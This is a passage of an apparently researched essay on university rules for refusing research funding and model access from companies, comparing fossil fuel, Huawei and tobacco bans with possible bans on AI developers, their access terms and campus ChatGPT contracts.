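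The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence against subtle bias. It is stronger evidence against crude interference, such as a company rewriting a professor's paper, because Columbia's committee also met critics of the industry, including the student group Sunrise Columbia, who would have had a strong reason to report any case they knew of.

Columbia's committee also noted that fossil fuel companies had supported research the industry had reason to fear, including unprecedented sampling of carbon dioxide in the oceans and basic modelling of the atmosphere. Researchers can evidently accept a company's money and still do work that may harm its business, which is one reason to be careful about inferring bias from funding alone. But ExxonMobil kept its own accurate climate research private, so an honest study protects the public only if someone other than the sponsor can publish it.

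### Academics' own reasons to criticise AI

Some philosophers argue that academic incentives already push research on AI in the opposite direction from company money. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* cites Peter Königs's argument that journals are more likely to publish an article on AI if it criticises the technology. Philosophers also win grants largely by identifying ethical problems that need more research. They have personal reasons to resent AI too, since it has forced them to redesign their courses and may reduce the status that comes with expertise. The essay repeats the psychologist Paul Bloom's comparison of asking academics about AI to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

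These incentives are plausible, and nobody has to disclose them. But the essay doesn't count published articles or compare rejection rates, so the evidence for their effect is weaker than the evidence on drug funding. It also concedes that whether philosophers write too much criticism depends on how harmful AI is. If the technology has serious faults, a mostly critical literature could be accurate.

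Even if philosophers are biased against AI, their bias would not cancel a company's. Hostile articles about surveillance, however many there were, would not correct an overly favorable safety test of a particular model, because they address a different question. The people who run those tests are mostly computer scientists, and the essay gives no reason to think that computer science journals reward hostility to AI.

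## What happened when universities restricted a funder

Universities seldom refuse a funder because of evidence that its money biased their research. Princeton cut off coal and tar sands companies over their carbon emissions. Oxford, MIT and Berkeley stopped taking new money from the Chinese technology company Huawei when it was accused of crimes and spying. Schools of public health gave up tobacco money because smoking kills people. Unlike the proposals that failed at UC and Stanford, these bans took effect, so researchers can examine what the universities lost and how long the bans lasted.

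### How Princeton chose its targets

In February 2020 Divest Princeton, a group of students and alumni, petitioned Princeton University to sell its fossil fuel investments and accept no new research money from the industry. Under a policy from 1987, Princeton divests from a company on ethical grounds only if the company's behaviour conflicts substantially with the university's central values, and it then also reconsiders gifts, purchases and partnerships. It had taken this step only twice before, over apartheid in South Africa and genocide in Darfur, according to The Nation's *Princeton Activists Just Won a Historic Victory for Climate Research*.

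In May 2021 Princeton's trustees decided to dissociate from companies in thermal coal (burned in power stations) and tar sands oil, and from companies that spread disinformation about climate change. They left the exact criteria to others. *New Report Details Proposed Criteria For Fossil-Fuel Dissociation* (Bonette, 2022) describes those that a panel of eight professors proposed a year later. Princeton would evaluate any company that earned at least 10 per cent of its revenue from producing thermal coal, or that produced at least 5 million tons a year. The panel proposed similar measures for coal-fired power stations and barrels of tar sands oil. Companies would get written notice and 60 days to respond, and Princeton could resume ties with those that reformed. The panel also proposed an exemption for companies that mainly serve developing countries. For disinformation, it could offer only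 a scorecard as "a starting point for deliberation".

Princeton's trustees named 90 companies in their September 2022 ban, all of them for coal or tar sands. They named none for disinformation, partly because they had no quantitative standard for it, according to the university's *Princeton dissociates from segments of fossil fuel industry* (2022). ExxonMobil was on the list, but BP and Shell were not, and BP kept funding Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative.

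The number of companies on the list is a poor measure of how many relationships the ban affected. The Daily Princetonian (2022) reported that Princeton had current or recent financial ties with only 10 of the 90. By January 2026 the list had grown to more than 1,700 companies, according to *Princeton Reverses Course on Fossil Fuel Divestment* (Tomlinson and Bonette, 2026). The most likely explanation is that Princeton had applied its criteria to many more companies, most of which had never paid for research there.

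### What the ban cost, and why Princeton relaxed it

Fossil fuel companies had given Princeton $26 million for research in the five years before the ban, by The Nation's count, or about $5 million a year. The ban did not affect all of this funding, since BP could continue. To replace part of the lost funding, Princeton created an Energy Research Fund of up to $2 million a year (Andlinger Center for Energy and the Environment, *Princeton establishes Energy Research Fund*, 2022). The Andlinger Center had the most to lose. ExxonMobil had renewed its partnership there in 2020 and expected it to run until 2025 (Bonette, *Trustees Vote to Divest and Dissociate from Fossil Fuel Companies*, 2022).

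Professors who spoke to the student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian, did not report serious trouble paying for their projects, but several said the ban had held back their research (*Energy researchers report surprise, enthusiasm at reinstated fossil fuel funding*). Sankaran Sundaresan, a chemical engineer who had worked with ExxonMobil for more than 30 years, said it had slowed several projects, including one on making ammonia. Sundaresan added that nobody had asked what the company's money was paying for. Lynn Loo, a former director of the Andlinger Center, said that contact with ExxonMobil's scientists mattered more than the money. People at the company had credited those conversations with bringing the idea of net-zero emissions into its discussions.

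On 3 October 2024 Princeton's provost, dean of the faculty and dean for research relaxed the university's ban on funding from fossil fuel companies. They said the ban had "a disparate and unfair impact across our faculty" (quoted in Brinded, 2024, *Princeton University to allow research grants from fossil fuel companies*). Scholars working on environmental problems had lost outside funding and access to partners. Listed companies may now fund research projects that aim to reduce the environmental harm of carbon emissions, provided that the faculty can publish the results. They still may not give broader funding or gifts.

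A ban on one industry always does most harm to researchers whose work interests that industry. In 2022, an engineer at Princeton working on carbon capture could lose a sponsor, while a historian lost nothing. That unfairness is also a reason to compensate the researchers affected. Princeton could have afforded a larger fund, since its $1.7 billion in fossil fuel holdings made up 4.5 per cent of its endowment, which was therefore worth about $38 billion. The loss of partners is the better reason for the change, because no internal fund could have replaced ExxonMobil's engineers or its data.

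Critics thought the new conditions were too loose. Anna Buretta of Sunrise Princeton, a student group, said the permitted research was vaguely defined and cited a congressional report on how BP had used its relationship with the university to promote carbon capture. Chris Greig, who had helped lead a study sponsored by BP and ExxonMobil, told Perry that Princeton should have started with this rule (*Princeton to Accept Certain Fossil Fuel Funds*, 2024).

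The 2024 rule is almost the reverse of UC's failed tobacco proposal, which would have refused tobacco companies' money only for research where they had a stake in the results. Princeton accepts oil companies' money for research on cutting carbon emissions, and those companies have a large stake in whether carbon capture is practical. The rule makes sense if the purpose is to speed up useful research, but it does little to prevent bias. Outsiders are also now less able to check for bias, because the university stopped disclosing which listed companies it had recently dealt with.

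Companies may be slow to come back. Greig suspected that the ban had damaged Princeton's reputation with them. BP's partnership with Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative, which the ban had never covered, ended in 2025 after 25 years. Stephen Pacala, who directed the initiative, said the decision was mutual and that BP was no longer ahead of its industry on climate (Opperman, 2025, *Princeton’s Carbon Mitigation Initiative and BP End 25-Year Partnership*).

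Princeton's second reversal, in June 2026, concerned its investments. Princo, the company that manages the endowment, had sold its holdings in all publicly traded fossil fuel companies, going further than the trustees' decision on coal and tar sands required. Princo's new president ended that wider exclusion, saying the endowment needed more flexibility while universities were under financial strain. The trustees' order to stay out of coal and tar sands remains in force, according to Princo's *Update on Net-Zero Endowment Goal* (2026), and the announcement did not change the rules on research funding.

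### Amsterdam's "no, unless"

On 20 April 2023, the executive board of Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam announced that the university would enter no new research partnerships with fossil fuel companies unless they demonstrably committed themselves to the Paris climate agreement. Research already under way could finish, according to Ad Valvas' *VU Amsterdam breaks from fossil fuel industry*. Princeton also allows exceptions, but it added them later and judges the project rather than the company.

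VU Amsterdam took almost another year to define its terms. Its *VU Framework on Fossil Free Research*, in force since 9 April 2024, identifies fossil fuel companies by their code in the Global Industry Classification Standard, which investors use to sort companies by business. It also covers their majority-owned subsidiaries. A researcher who wants to work with one of these companies must collect evidence from it that its business model, handling of climate risk and emissions targets fit the Paris agreement. A committee of six staff members, none of whom may have such a partnership, checks this evidence against independent ratings and normally gives its advice within 20 working days. The executive board then decides, and must explain any departure from the advice.

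Stanford's committee thought that administrators had no authority to decide which climate plans were credible. VU partly avoids that problem by relying on outside raters, although someone at the university still has to choose the raters and set the minimum rating. The ratings can also be old. Leiden University's *List of fossil fuel companies assessed on Paris alignment* (2024), which serves a similar purpose, classed BP as not aligned using data from a year earlier.

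VU's framework does not cover internships or student theses, because Dutch law treats them as education, and it allows companies to attend careers events. It discourages private work for the companies but does not ban it. A VU geologist might therefore be barred from running a joint project with an oil company but still be allowed to advise it for a fee, provided they follow the ordinary rules on outside work and make clear that the university is not involved.

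VU Amsterdam's *VU fossil free* presents the policy as still in force. NL Times' *Utrecht University also tightening requirements for working with fossil industry* reports that the University of Amsterdam adopted similar conditions in July 2023 and that Utrecht announced its own plans. After Shell stopped meeting the requirements at Erasmus University Rotterdam, student associations there could no longer make new agreements with it, according to Erasmus Magazine's *EFR has to cut ties with Shell and fears financial consequences*. Blondeel and Pattberg warn in *Toward a fossil free research norm in Dutch higher education* that such policies remain contested and that a changing political climate could undo them.

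### Huawei

Huawei is the closest precedent for refusing an AI developer, because it is a technology company that funded computing research, including AI. In December 2018, Stanford announced a moratorium on gifts, affiliate fees and other support from Huawei. Oxford followed on 8 January 2019, citing "public concerns" about British partnerships with the company. According to BBC News' *Oxford University suspends Huawei donations and sponsorships*, the university stopped seeking new research contracts and donations but kept two existing projects, worth £692,000 in total. South China Morning Post's *Oxford University suspends donor ties with Chinese tech giant Huawei* reported that Oxford's donations committee made the decision and planned to review it within three to six months.

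On 28 January 2019 the US government announced criminal charges against Huawei, including theft of trade secrets and sanctions violations. Two days later Berkeley banned new research funding from the company and its affiliates. Huawei had given Berkeley about $9 million over eight years, and its existing support for AI research there continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Major U.S. research universities are cutting ties with Chinese telecom giant Huawei* (2019). In April MIT announced that it would make no new agreements with Huawei or another Chinese company, ZTE, because of federal sanctions investigations. MIT had fewer than five agreements with Huawei and none with ZTE. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, said the university would reconsider if Huawei resolved its legal problems, according to The Tech's *MIT instates new review process for ‘elevated-risk’ international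 proposals* (2019).

None of these universities accused Huawei of misusing their researchers' work. Randy Katz, the vice chancellor who imposed Berkeley's ban, called the company a "responsible" research partner. Stanford's administrators knew of nothing inappropriate in Huawei's past support, which made some professors question the policy, according to The Stanford Daily's *Faculty question moratorium on Huawei research funding as U.S.-China tensions intensify*. But the universities also had federal funding to protect. Congress had barred defence money from going to institutions that relied on certain Huawei equipment, and UC San Diego alone spent more than $1 billion a year on research, mostly from federal sources. Berkeley's $9 million was easy to give up by comparison. Zuber said, though, that nobody in government had threatened MIT's funding.

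The University of California followed in 2019 with a systemwide moratorium on Huawei that covered much more than grants. The university would not buy Huawei's equipment, join a consortium with it, license inventions to it or exchange technical information with it. Campuses were also to review pending publications that UC researchers had co-written with people at Huawei. The university exempted Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary, because the government had not acted against it. It still recommended that campuses consider refusing Futurewei's money. UC San Diego's *Huawei Moratorium* describes the restriction as indefinite.

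Under UC's rule on funding sources, only the Regents can refuse a source, but in its Huawei moratorium UC cited criminal charges and export controls and mentioned no vote by the Regents. UC could argue that the rule restrains departments and not its central administration, or that export law left it little choice. Either way, two universities that had rejected tobacco bans on academic freedom grounds cut off Huawei within months, with far less debate.

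Universities would probably treat a Chinese AI developer as they treated Huawei if the US government brought similar charges against it. The precedent is much weaker for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because all three take part in the federal government's Genesis Mission. Federal pressure made it prudent to drop Huawei, but dropping an American developer might put a university at odds with the federal government, its largest funder.

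### A tobacco ban that lasted

On 24 January 2002, the faculty of Harvard's School of Public Health voted to refuse grants, gifts and anything else of value from companies that make or sell tobacco or have other ties to the industry. According to the school's two-sentence *Policy on Tobacco-Related Companies*, the American Legacy Foundation supplied the list of companies. The school was still applying the policy in 2018.

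The vote cost the school almost nothing. The Harvard Crimson reported that the school had taken no tobacco-related gifts since 1997, and that its last had been $20,000 from Kraft, which Philip Morris owned. Federal agencies supplied $101 million of the school's $125.3 million in research grants in 2001. The ban also made the school eligible for money from the American Legacy Foundation, which had set aside $2.5 million for schools of public health that refused tobacco grants and which decided which companies the ban covered.

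In 2018, Harvard's School of Public Health and 16 other schools refused money from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Philip Morris International had promised the foundation almost $1 billion over twelve years, but the foundation's president insisted that the company had no control over it. According to Vrotsos in *School of Public Health Rejects Funds from Tobacco-Linked Foundation*, Karen Emmons, a dean at Harvard, said the refusal followed from the 2002 policy. Harvard's policy refers to companies, so applying it to a nominally independent foundation took some interpretation.

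Some other schools have rules that address such cases more directly. The LSU School of Public Health refuses money from organisations that are political or "scientific" surrogates for the industry. The UNC School of Medicine also forbids its faculty to speak or consult for tobacco companies. The University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine keeps a list of companies and promises to help affected researchers look for other funds. It exempts programmes funded by tobacco taxes or the industry's 1998 legal settlement, money that came from the companies but that they no longer control.

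### Cost and durability

| University | Who decided | Ground | Target | Main exceptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, 2022 | Trustees | Carbon emissions | Companies above set levels of coal or tar sands activity | From 2024, projects to reduce harm from emissions | Ban relaxed after two years |
| VU Amsterdam, 2023 | Executive board | Climate change | Companies with certain industry codes, and their majority-owned subsidiaries | Companies that meet Paris criteria; existing projects; teaching | Still presented as in force |
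| Oxford, 2019 | Donations committee | Public concerns about Huawei | One named company | Existing projects | Suspension, subject to review |
| MIT, 2019 | Senior administrators | Federal sanctions investigations | Two named companies | Existing projects | Very small effect on research |
| Berkeley, then all of UC, 2019 | Vice chancellor, then central administration | Criminal charges and export controls | One named company and its affiliates | Existing projects; American subsidiary | Indefinite |
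| Harvard School of Public Health, 2002 | Faculty of the school | Harm to health | Companies on an outside body's list | None stated | Still applied in 2018 |

How long a ban lasted seems to have depended more on how much the university gave up than on who adopted the ban or how good the reason was. Harvard's school had already stopped taking the money it banned. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *ORA.3 Organization Policy on Tobacco Company Funding*, an analysis predicted that a tobacco ban would have an insignificant effect on the medical school, which still let researchers renew existing grants for several years before it stopped taking the money. Princeton's ban interrupted active relationships that professors valued, and they kept objecting until the administration gave way. Six cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a ban on funding from AI developers would be easy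 to sustain in a history department but would face constant pressure in computer science.

### Drafting a ban on AI developers

No university or department appears to have banned research funding from AI developers, so there is no existing wording to copy. The tobacco wording would be a poor model because an "AI-related company" is harder to recognise than a "tobacco-related company" and could be a bank, a carmaker or a hospital chain. VU's industry codes don't help much either, because the classification scheme has no category for companies that train AI models. It lists Amazon under retail, Nvidia under semiconductors, Microsoft under software, and Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, under interactive media.

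A numerical threshold like Princeton's is more promising. A 2025 California law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A university could adopt that definition and write: "The university will accept no research contract, gift or affiliate fee from a frontier developer, or from any organisation that controls or is controlled by a frontier developer."

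This would cover Anthropic and OpenAI, and almost certainly Google and Meta. The clause on control would extend it to everything else Alphabet owns, including its self-driving car company Waymo, so a civil engineer could not take Waymo's money to study traffic at road junctions. UC exempted Huawei's American subsidiary to avoid some of this overreach. But if a university exempted all subsidiaries, Alphabet could pay for AI research through one of them.

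Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are harder to classify. All three have trained their own models, and the rule would apply to them if any of those models passed the threshold. Companies often do not publish how much computing power they used in training, so the university might have to rely on outside estimates. Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, without controlling either. If Microsoft's and Amazon's own models fell below the threshold, both companies could still fund safety research on models they expect to profit from. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers and gains when the industry grows.

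The university could add companies that own a substantial share of a frontier developer, say 5 per cent. That would probably cover Microsoft and Amazon, but it might also cover investment funds with no influence over how anyone trains a model. The university could add major suppliers to cover Nvidia, but then it would have to consider other chipmakers, data centre builders and perhaps electricity companies. The list would also need constant revision, since a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper.

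Including purchases would widen a ban on AI developers further. Princeton and UC both included them, but Princeton could avoid buying from most coal companies with little disruption. Many universities run their email and documents on Google's or Microsoft's software, and researchers need licences and credits to use AI models. A university would almost have to limit its ban to research funding, and then explain why it buys from a company whose grants it refuses.

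### Foundations and shareholders

The draft would cover Google.org, Google's charitable arm, because it belongs to the company. It would also cover the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, because the draft includes organisations that control a developer. In 2025 the foundation promised $25 billion for work that includes curing diseases. A cancer laboratory would lose access to that money under the rule, though the people who drafted it may have been thinking only of chatbots.

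The draft usually does not cover private foundations. Jensen Huang's foundation, for example, gets its wealth from Nvidia shares, but Nvidia does not control it. The schools that restricted tobacco funding would have looked at where the money came from. That test worked for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose only large funder was a cigarette company. The same test could exclude the Gates Foundation, one of the largest funders of global health research, if it were applied to technology fortunes, because Bill Gates became rich at Microsoft.

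Donors who hold shares in AI developers may have more at stake in the research than the companies' own foundations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which supports university research on AI safety. Such a donor may care far more about safety than about the investment, but a university that refused Anthropic's grants to avoid bias would have trouble explaining why it accepted money for the same research from one of Anthropic's investors.

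A rule against all shareholders would be far too broad, since anyone with a pension in an index fund probably owns a little of Microsoft and Nvidia, as does nearly every university endowment. A university could refuse only donors whose stake in a developer exceeded a large sum, but it would have to ask about their investments, which private donors don't have to publish and can change at any time. For shareholders, disclosure and review of each gift are more practical than a ban, particularly if the gift pays to test a model made by a company the donor partly owns.

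Universities could simplify the main rule by naming the companies they would refuse, as Oxford and MIT did in their Huawei decisions. MIT also indicated what would make it reconsider. A university that named OpenAI, for example, would not have to define an AI developer or set a computing threshold, but it would need a reason for refusing OpenAI's money that did not apply equally to Microsoft's.

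## Whether a university can refuse model access

A university could refuse OpenAI's grants and still let its researchers use OpenAI's models. Refusing the models too would go further than any tobacco ban did, because a scientist without tobacco money could still buy cigarettes. A closed AI model runs only on computers controlled by its developer or the developer's partners, so researchers can do only what the developer permits. Most researchers can pay to use the model, but some studies need special permission, and a university that kept its researchers from getting that permission would end those studies.

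A university has the most power to refuse model access when researchers have no other way to get it. Anyone can open a paid account in a few minutes without telling the university, but the most restricted kinds of access usually require an agreement with the institution.

### What developers offer and what they withhold

Researchers can buy the most basic kind of access through an API, a connection that lets their own software send a model thousands of questions automatically. The developer decides which countries it serves, how fast customers may send requests and what the model will answer. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic was blocking professional biology questions on its Claude Fable models because the answers could have harmful as well as beneficial uses. A ban on research funding would not affect paid access. If the university banned buying access with its funds, professors could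 still use their own money unless it also forbade them to use the model for work.

Free credits mostly change who pays for model access. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes grants, normally of $1,000, for AI safety research, and OpenAI offers up to $1,000 for similar work. Both programmes cover only models that anyone can pay to use, and recipients must follow the same usage rules as other customers. Refusing these credits would cost a researcher $1,000 but would not stop the experiment. Google offers academics a little more, with both credits and higher rate limits, according to its *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

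A company can also offer researchers access without going through their university. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes an offer, open since 23 November 2026, that gives each approved researcher three free seats for up to a year. Some researchers get the seats through their institution, which could decline to set them up. Others sign up directly, as with Anthropic's laboratory seats.

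Some models for biology require the developer's approval, not just payment. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that the company approves each user of GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, and that academic laboratories in the United States apply through a separate plan. For biological work with its general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to have authority to sign for the organisation and to have obtained its internal approvals. Anthropic has been developing a similar programme with the US government for its Mythos models. A university could block such access by declining to apply. Its biologists would then have to use a less capable model or one that refuses many of their questions.

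Early access lets outsiders test a model before its release. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (December 2024) invited safety researchers to apply to use the company's forthcoming models. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for what it calls a very limited number of testing partnerships. Researchers whose university refused early access could run the same tests after the release, but too late to affect the company's decision to release the model.

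The deepest access is to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, or to internal records such as the training data. Researchers with the weights can examine what happens inside a model as it answers, or retrain it to see whether its safety measures still work. The developers' credit programmes do not offer this access for their leading closed models, so an outside researcher would have to negotiate it privately. A university would probably have to sign the contract. If it refused, the study could not go ahead there, and perhaps nobody outside the company would do it.

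Hennessy claims that a restriction on funding restricts research. For this work, that is literally true of a restriction on access, so the presumption in the researcher's favour should be strongest here. A university should have to identify a problem with the terms, not just with the company.

### Terms that a university could object to

University rules on open research typically resemble Columbia's, which bans agreements that let outsiders control publication. Most of the developers' published terms would comply, because the developers' rules for credits and early access do not require researchers to submit their papers for approval. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, an older document that refers to GPT-3, welcomes research on the company's API. It asks researchers to report safety and security problems immediately but sets no waiting period before they publish.

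The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars each side from making any public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. Read literally, this would cover thanking OpenAI for access in a paper, an acknowledgement that many universities and journals require. The agreement also takes priority over the sharing policy if the two conflict. OpenAI seems unlikely to object, but a university would be wise to get written permission.

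Anthropic's science credits raise the opposite problem, because the programme's rules let Anthropic use the names, photographs and voices of recipients and their teams in advertising, worldwide and for ever, without asking again. Applicants grant this permission on behalf of their institution as well as themselves. Few universities would let one professor give an AI company permanent use of their name. A doctoral student who objects to the company could also appear in its advertisements because a supervisor applied. Applicants must confirm that they have the university's consent, so the university could prevent this by refusing consent unless Anthropic removes the clause.

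The rules also require recipients to take part in Anthropic's surveys and interviews in return for the credits, and the company may publish anonymised findings from them. This requirement does not restrict anyone's research.

Confidentiality terms matter little to an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give customers ownership of the model's answers, so a researcher can publish the questions and answers. But customers must protect anything they learn from Anthropic that they would reasonably understand to be confidential, even after the agreement ends. If a researcher is testing an unreleased model or studying internal records, the confidential information could include the main finding. OpenAI's early access terms contain no confidentiality clause, but they apply in addition to its ordinary business terms. A university with a rule like Columbia's should refuse such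 access unless the contract exempts research results or sets a short, definite delay, perhaps to let the company fix a security flaw.

All three developers restrict work on competing models. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to train them, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar ban. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models, except for models that sort or classify data and that the customer does not distribute. These clauses could affect ordinary computer science research. For example, a group might train a small model on a large one's answers and release it for others to check. The clauses would not breach Columbia's rule, because they do not restrict what the group may write, but they could breach a rule that researchers must share their models and data. They also limit which experiments the group can do.

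The developer can also withdraw access. Anthropic can end its standard agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or suspend a customer sooner if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its rules. OpenAI may stop early access without notice and suspend its special biology access at its sole discretion. Anthropic also decides who is eligible for free laboratory seats and can end the offer for a group that does not use Claude for 90 days.

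This can discourage unflattering papers, as the hope of a renewed grant can, though none of it amounts to censorship. The danger is greater in red-teaming, where researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, because their prompts look like misuse. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warned that good-faith researchers could lose their accounts. OpenAI invites researchers to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake. Anthropic can exempt people who already work closely with one of its employees, and directs others to a programme that pays for reports of certain weaknesses. The exemption gives outsiders a reason to stay on good terms with the company's staff.

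A university could ask the developer to promise not to withdraw access because of a study's results. For research on the models themselves, this would be more useful than another guarantee of the right to publish. A single professor is unlikely to get such a promise, but a university that buys thousands of licences might.

Under Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs*, recipients state that the credits will not harm Google's current or future ability to do business with their institution. This is probably meant to avoid breaking purchasing rules that disqualify a supplier for giving gifts. But professors could not honestly make that statement if their university had decided to stop buying from companies that fund its research.

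### Anthropic's enzyme discovery and the Copenhagen team

AI developers also do scientific research, so a company that supplies a laboratory may compete with it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, covers the dispute that followed. About 950 AI agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes, but Anthropic did not know what the new system does.

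Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already made essentially the same finding but had not yet published it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes his evidence. Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised filed a patent covering them in 2023. He had since used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. His team had analysed the same experimental data Anthropic's agents later used, and had shared that unpublished analysis with Claude. The newspaper reviewed messages and files that seemed to show Claude was extensively involved in his work.

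Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user's transcripts and that its biologists could not see them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company acknowledged that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre said his team had recognised the pattern more than a year earlier.

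Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not prove that it had. He thought it more plausible that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the announcement implied. Those people could have known about the enzymes without seeing his files. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field had heard about the systems, and patent applications normally become public after 18 months. Separate groups often reach the same result. But The Irish Times noted that Anthropic had not described its exact prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much direction Claude received.

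Mathematicians had recently raised a similar concern about OpenAI. After the company announced that it had solved a long-standing problem, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using its AI to work on the same problem.

How well a researcher's work is protected depends partly on the type of account. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customers' content. According to the legal site Terms.Law, the company's terms for personal accounts allow training unless the user turns it off. CNN reported that Mestre had used a private account. If a university banned Claude and its researchers quietly kept using it through personal accounts, their unpublished work could be less safe than under a university licence.

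Even the commercial terms are one-sided. They bar customers from using Claude to compete with Anthropic's products, but allow Anthropic to compete with a customer's research as long as it does not misuse the customer's files. People who apply for science credits also waive any claim over Anthropic developing something similar to what their application describes. A biologist with an unpublished discovery would therefore be safer leaving the crucial details out of the form.

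Mestre decided to move his projects to other models. This may not solve the problem, because OpenAI and Google are also developing AI for biology. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expected many scientists to hesitate before giving such tools unpublished results.

### What researchers could use instead

An open-weight model is free to download, and researchers can run it on their university's own computers, where no company can read their work or cut off their access. They can also study its internal workings, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Companies retire their closed models, and Anthropic supplies retired ones only in special cases.

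In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were some months behind the strongest closed ones. A historian who wants help transcribing letters could easily accept that gap, but someone who studies the dangers of the most capable models could not. For example, no test of an open-weight model can establish whether Claude deceives its users. OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, so a university that refused their support would have to decide whether downloading a free model counts as accepting it. A download probably should not count, because the researcher owes the company nothing and does not depend on it for anything further.

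Large open-weight models need expensive computers, which public programmes can sometimes provide. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give academics computing time. Its contributors have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it too depends partly on AI developers. Researchers also cannot run closed models on public supercomputers, because the developers do not release the weights.

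A university that refuses free credits for a closed model can pay the list price instead, if the model is on public sale. A fund the size of Princeton's, at $2 million a year, could replace 40 of Anthropic's largest project credits. Whether paying is better depends on why the university refused the credits. If it worries that free access makes researchers grateful or dependent, paying helps, though the company can still withdraw access. If it objects to what the company does, paying is worse, because the university is then giving the company money instead of accepting a donation from it.

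### When the university buys the access

A researcher who would refuse an AI developer's money may work at a university that pays the developer for its products. In February 2025 California State University announced a $17 million agreement with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT on its 23 campuses. Rodrigo (2026), in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*, reports that by March 2026 more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewing the agreement when it expired that June. Some thought the software harmed learning, and others asked why the university was buying it while closing programmes and laying off staff. More than 250 people signed in the two days after OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense became public, which suggests that the company's conduct also mattered to them.

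The University of Colorado agreed in February 2026 to pay OpenAI $2 million a year for three years, with annual renewal, to cover more than 100,000 people. That is less than $20 per person a year, or about the regular price of a standard Claude seat for one month. Hundreds of people signed a letter of dissent over secrecy, privacy, the environment and the influence of technology companies, according to CPR News' *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout*. The provost of the Boulder campus, Ann Stevens, acknowledged that the university had not consulted faculty, staff and students broadly, and promised to do so in future.

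About 28,000 people at Boulder were already using public AI tools through their university email accounts. Colorado's officials reasonably argued that a private system would improve research security by keeping sensitive data out of the training of public models. The Copenhagen dispute has made that argument more persuasive. Critics replied that people might use Colorado's public records law to obtain researchers' ChatGPT conversations from a university system.

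The University of California had no such agreement in March 2026, when Lilly Irani, a professor at UC San Diego, told Rodrigo she was ready to oppose one. By November the university had decided to pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year to give students access, according to The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026). Faculty warned that the deal could look like an endorsement of AI in every course. The usual defence of tobacco grants is that accepting money is not an endorsement. That defence is harder to apply to a purchase, since a university that supplies a product to its students presumably thinks they should be able to use it. Stevens argued that Colorado's contract was a practical step and did not endorse a single supplier as a long-term solution.

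Professors who object to such a purchase have a much stronger claim to refuse to use the product than to stop the university from buying it. If colleagues' disapproval of a company should not block a professor's grant, one professor's disapproval should not decide what software everyone else may use. But the same respect for individual judgement means the university should not make scholars use a particular company's model in their research or teaching. Colorado says that use is optional. The union at California State was seeking a contractual right to opt out of new classroom technologies, which would protect its members better than an administrator's assurance.

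An opt-out is harder to honour in shared work. If a laboratory keeps its code and notes in a ChatGPT workspace, a postdoctoral researcher who refuses to use it may be unable to do their job, even if the university calls the software optional.

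## What individual refusal achieves

Refusing a developer's grant is easier than avoiding software that a whole laboratory uses, because a professor has to apply for a grant before receiving one. UC's 2005 resolution protects the right to decline funding, and opponents of bans often offer that right as the alternative. It is enough for supporters of a ban who only think it wrong to take a company's money themselves. But those who fear that the money will bias a whole field can do very little alone, because the company can offer it to somebody else.

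### Refusals on record

In March 2021 Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario who studies the social effects of AI, turned down $60,000 from Google. According to *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report republished by KTVZ, he had applied for the no-strings award the previous November because he thought Google was building a very strong ethical AI team. In December one of the team's co-leaders, Timnit Gebru, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google later dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell. Stark told Google he was declining the money in solidarity with both women, and announced his decision on Twitter.

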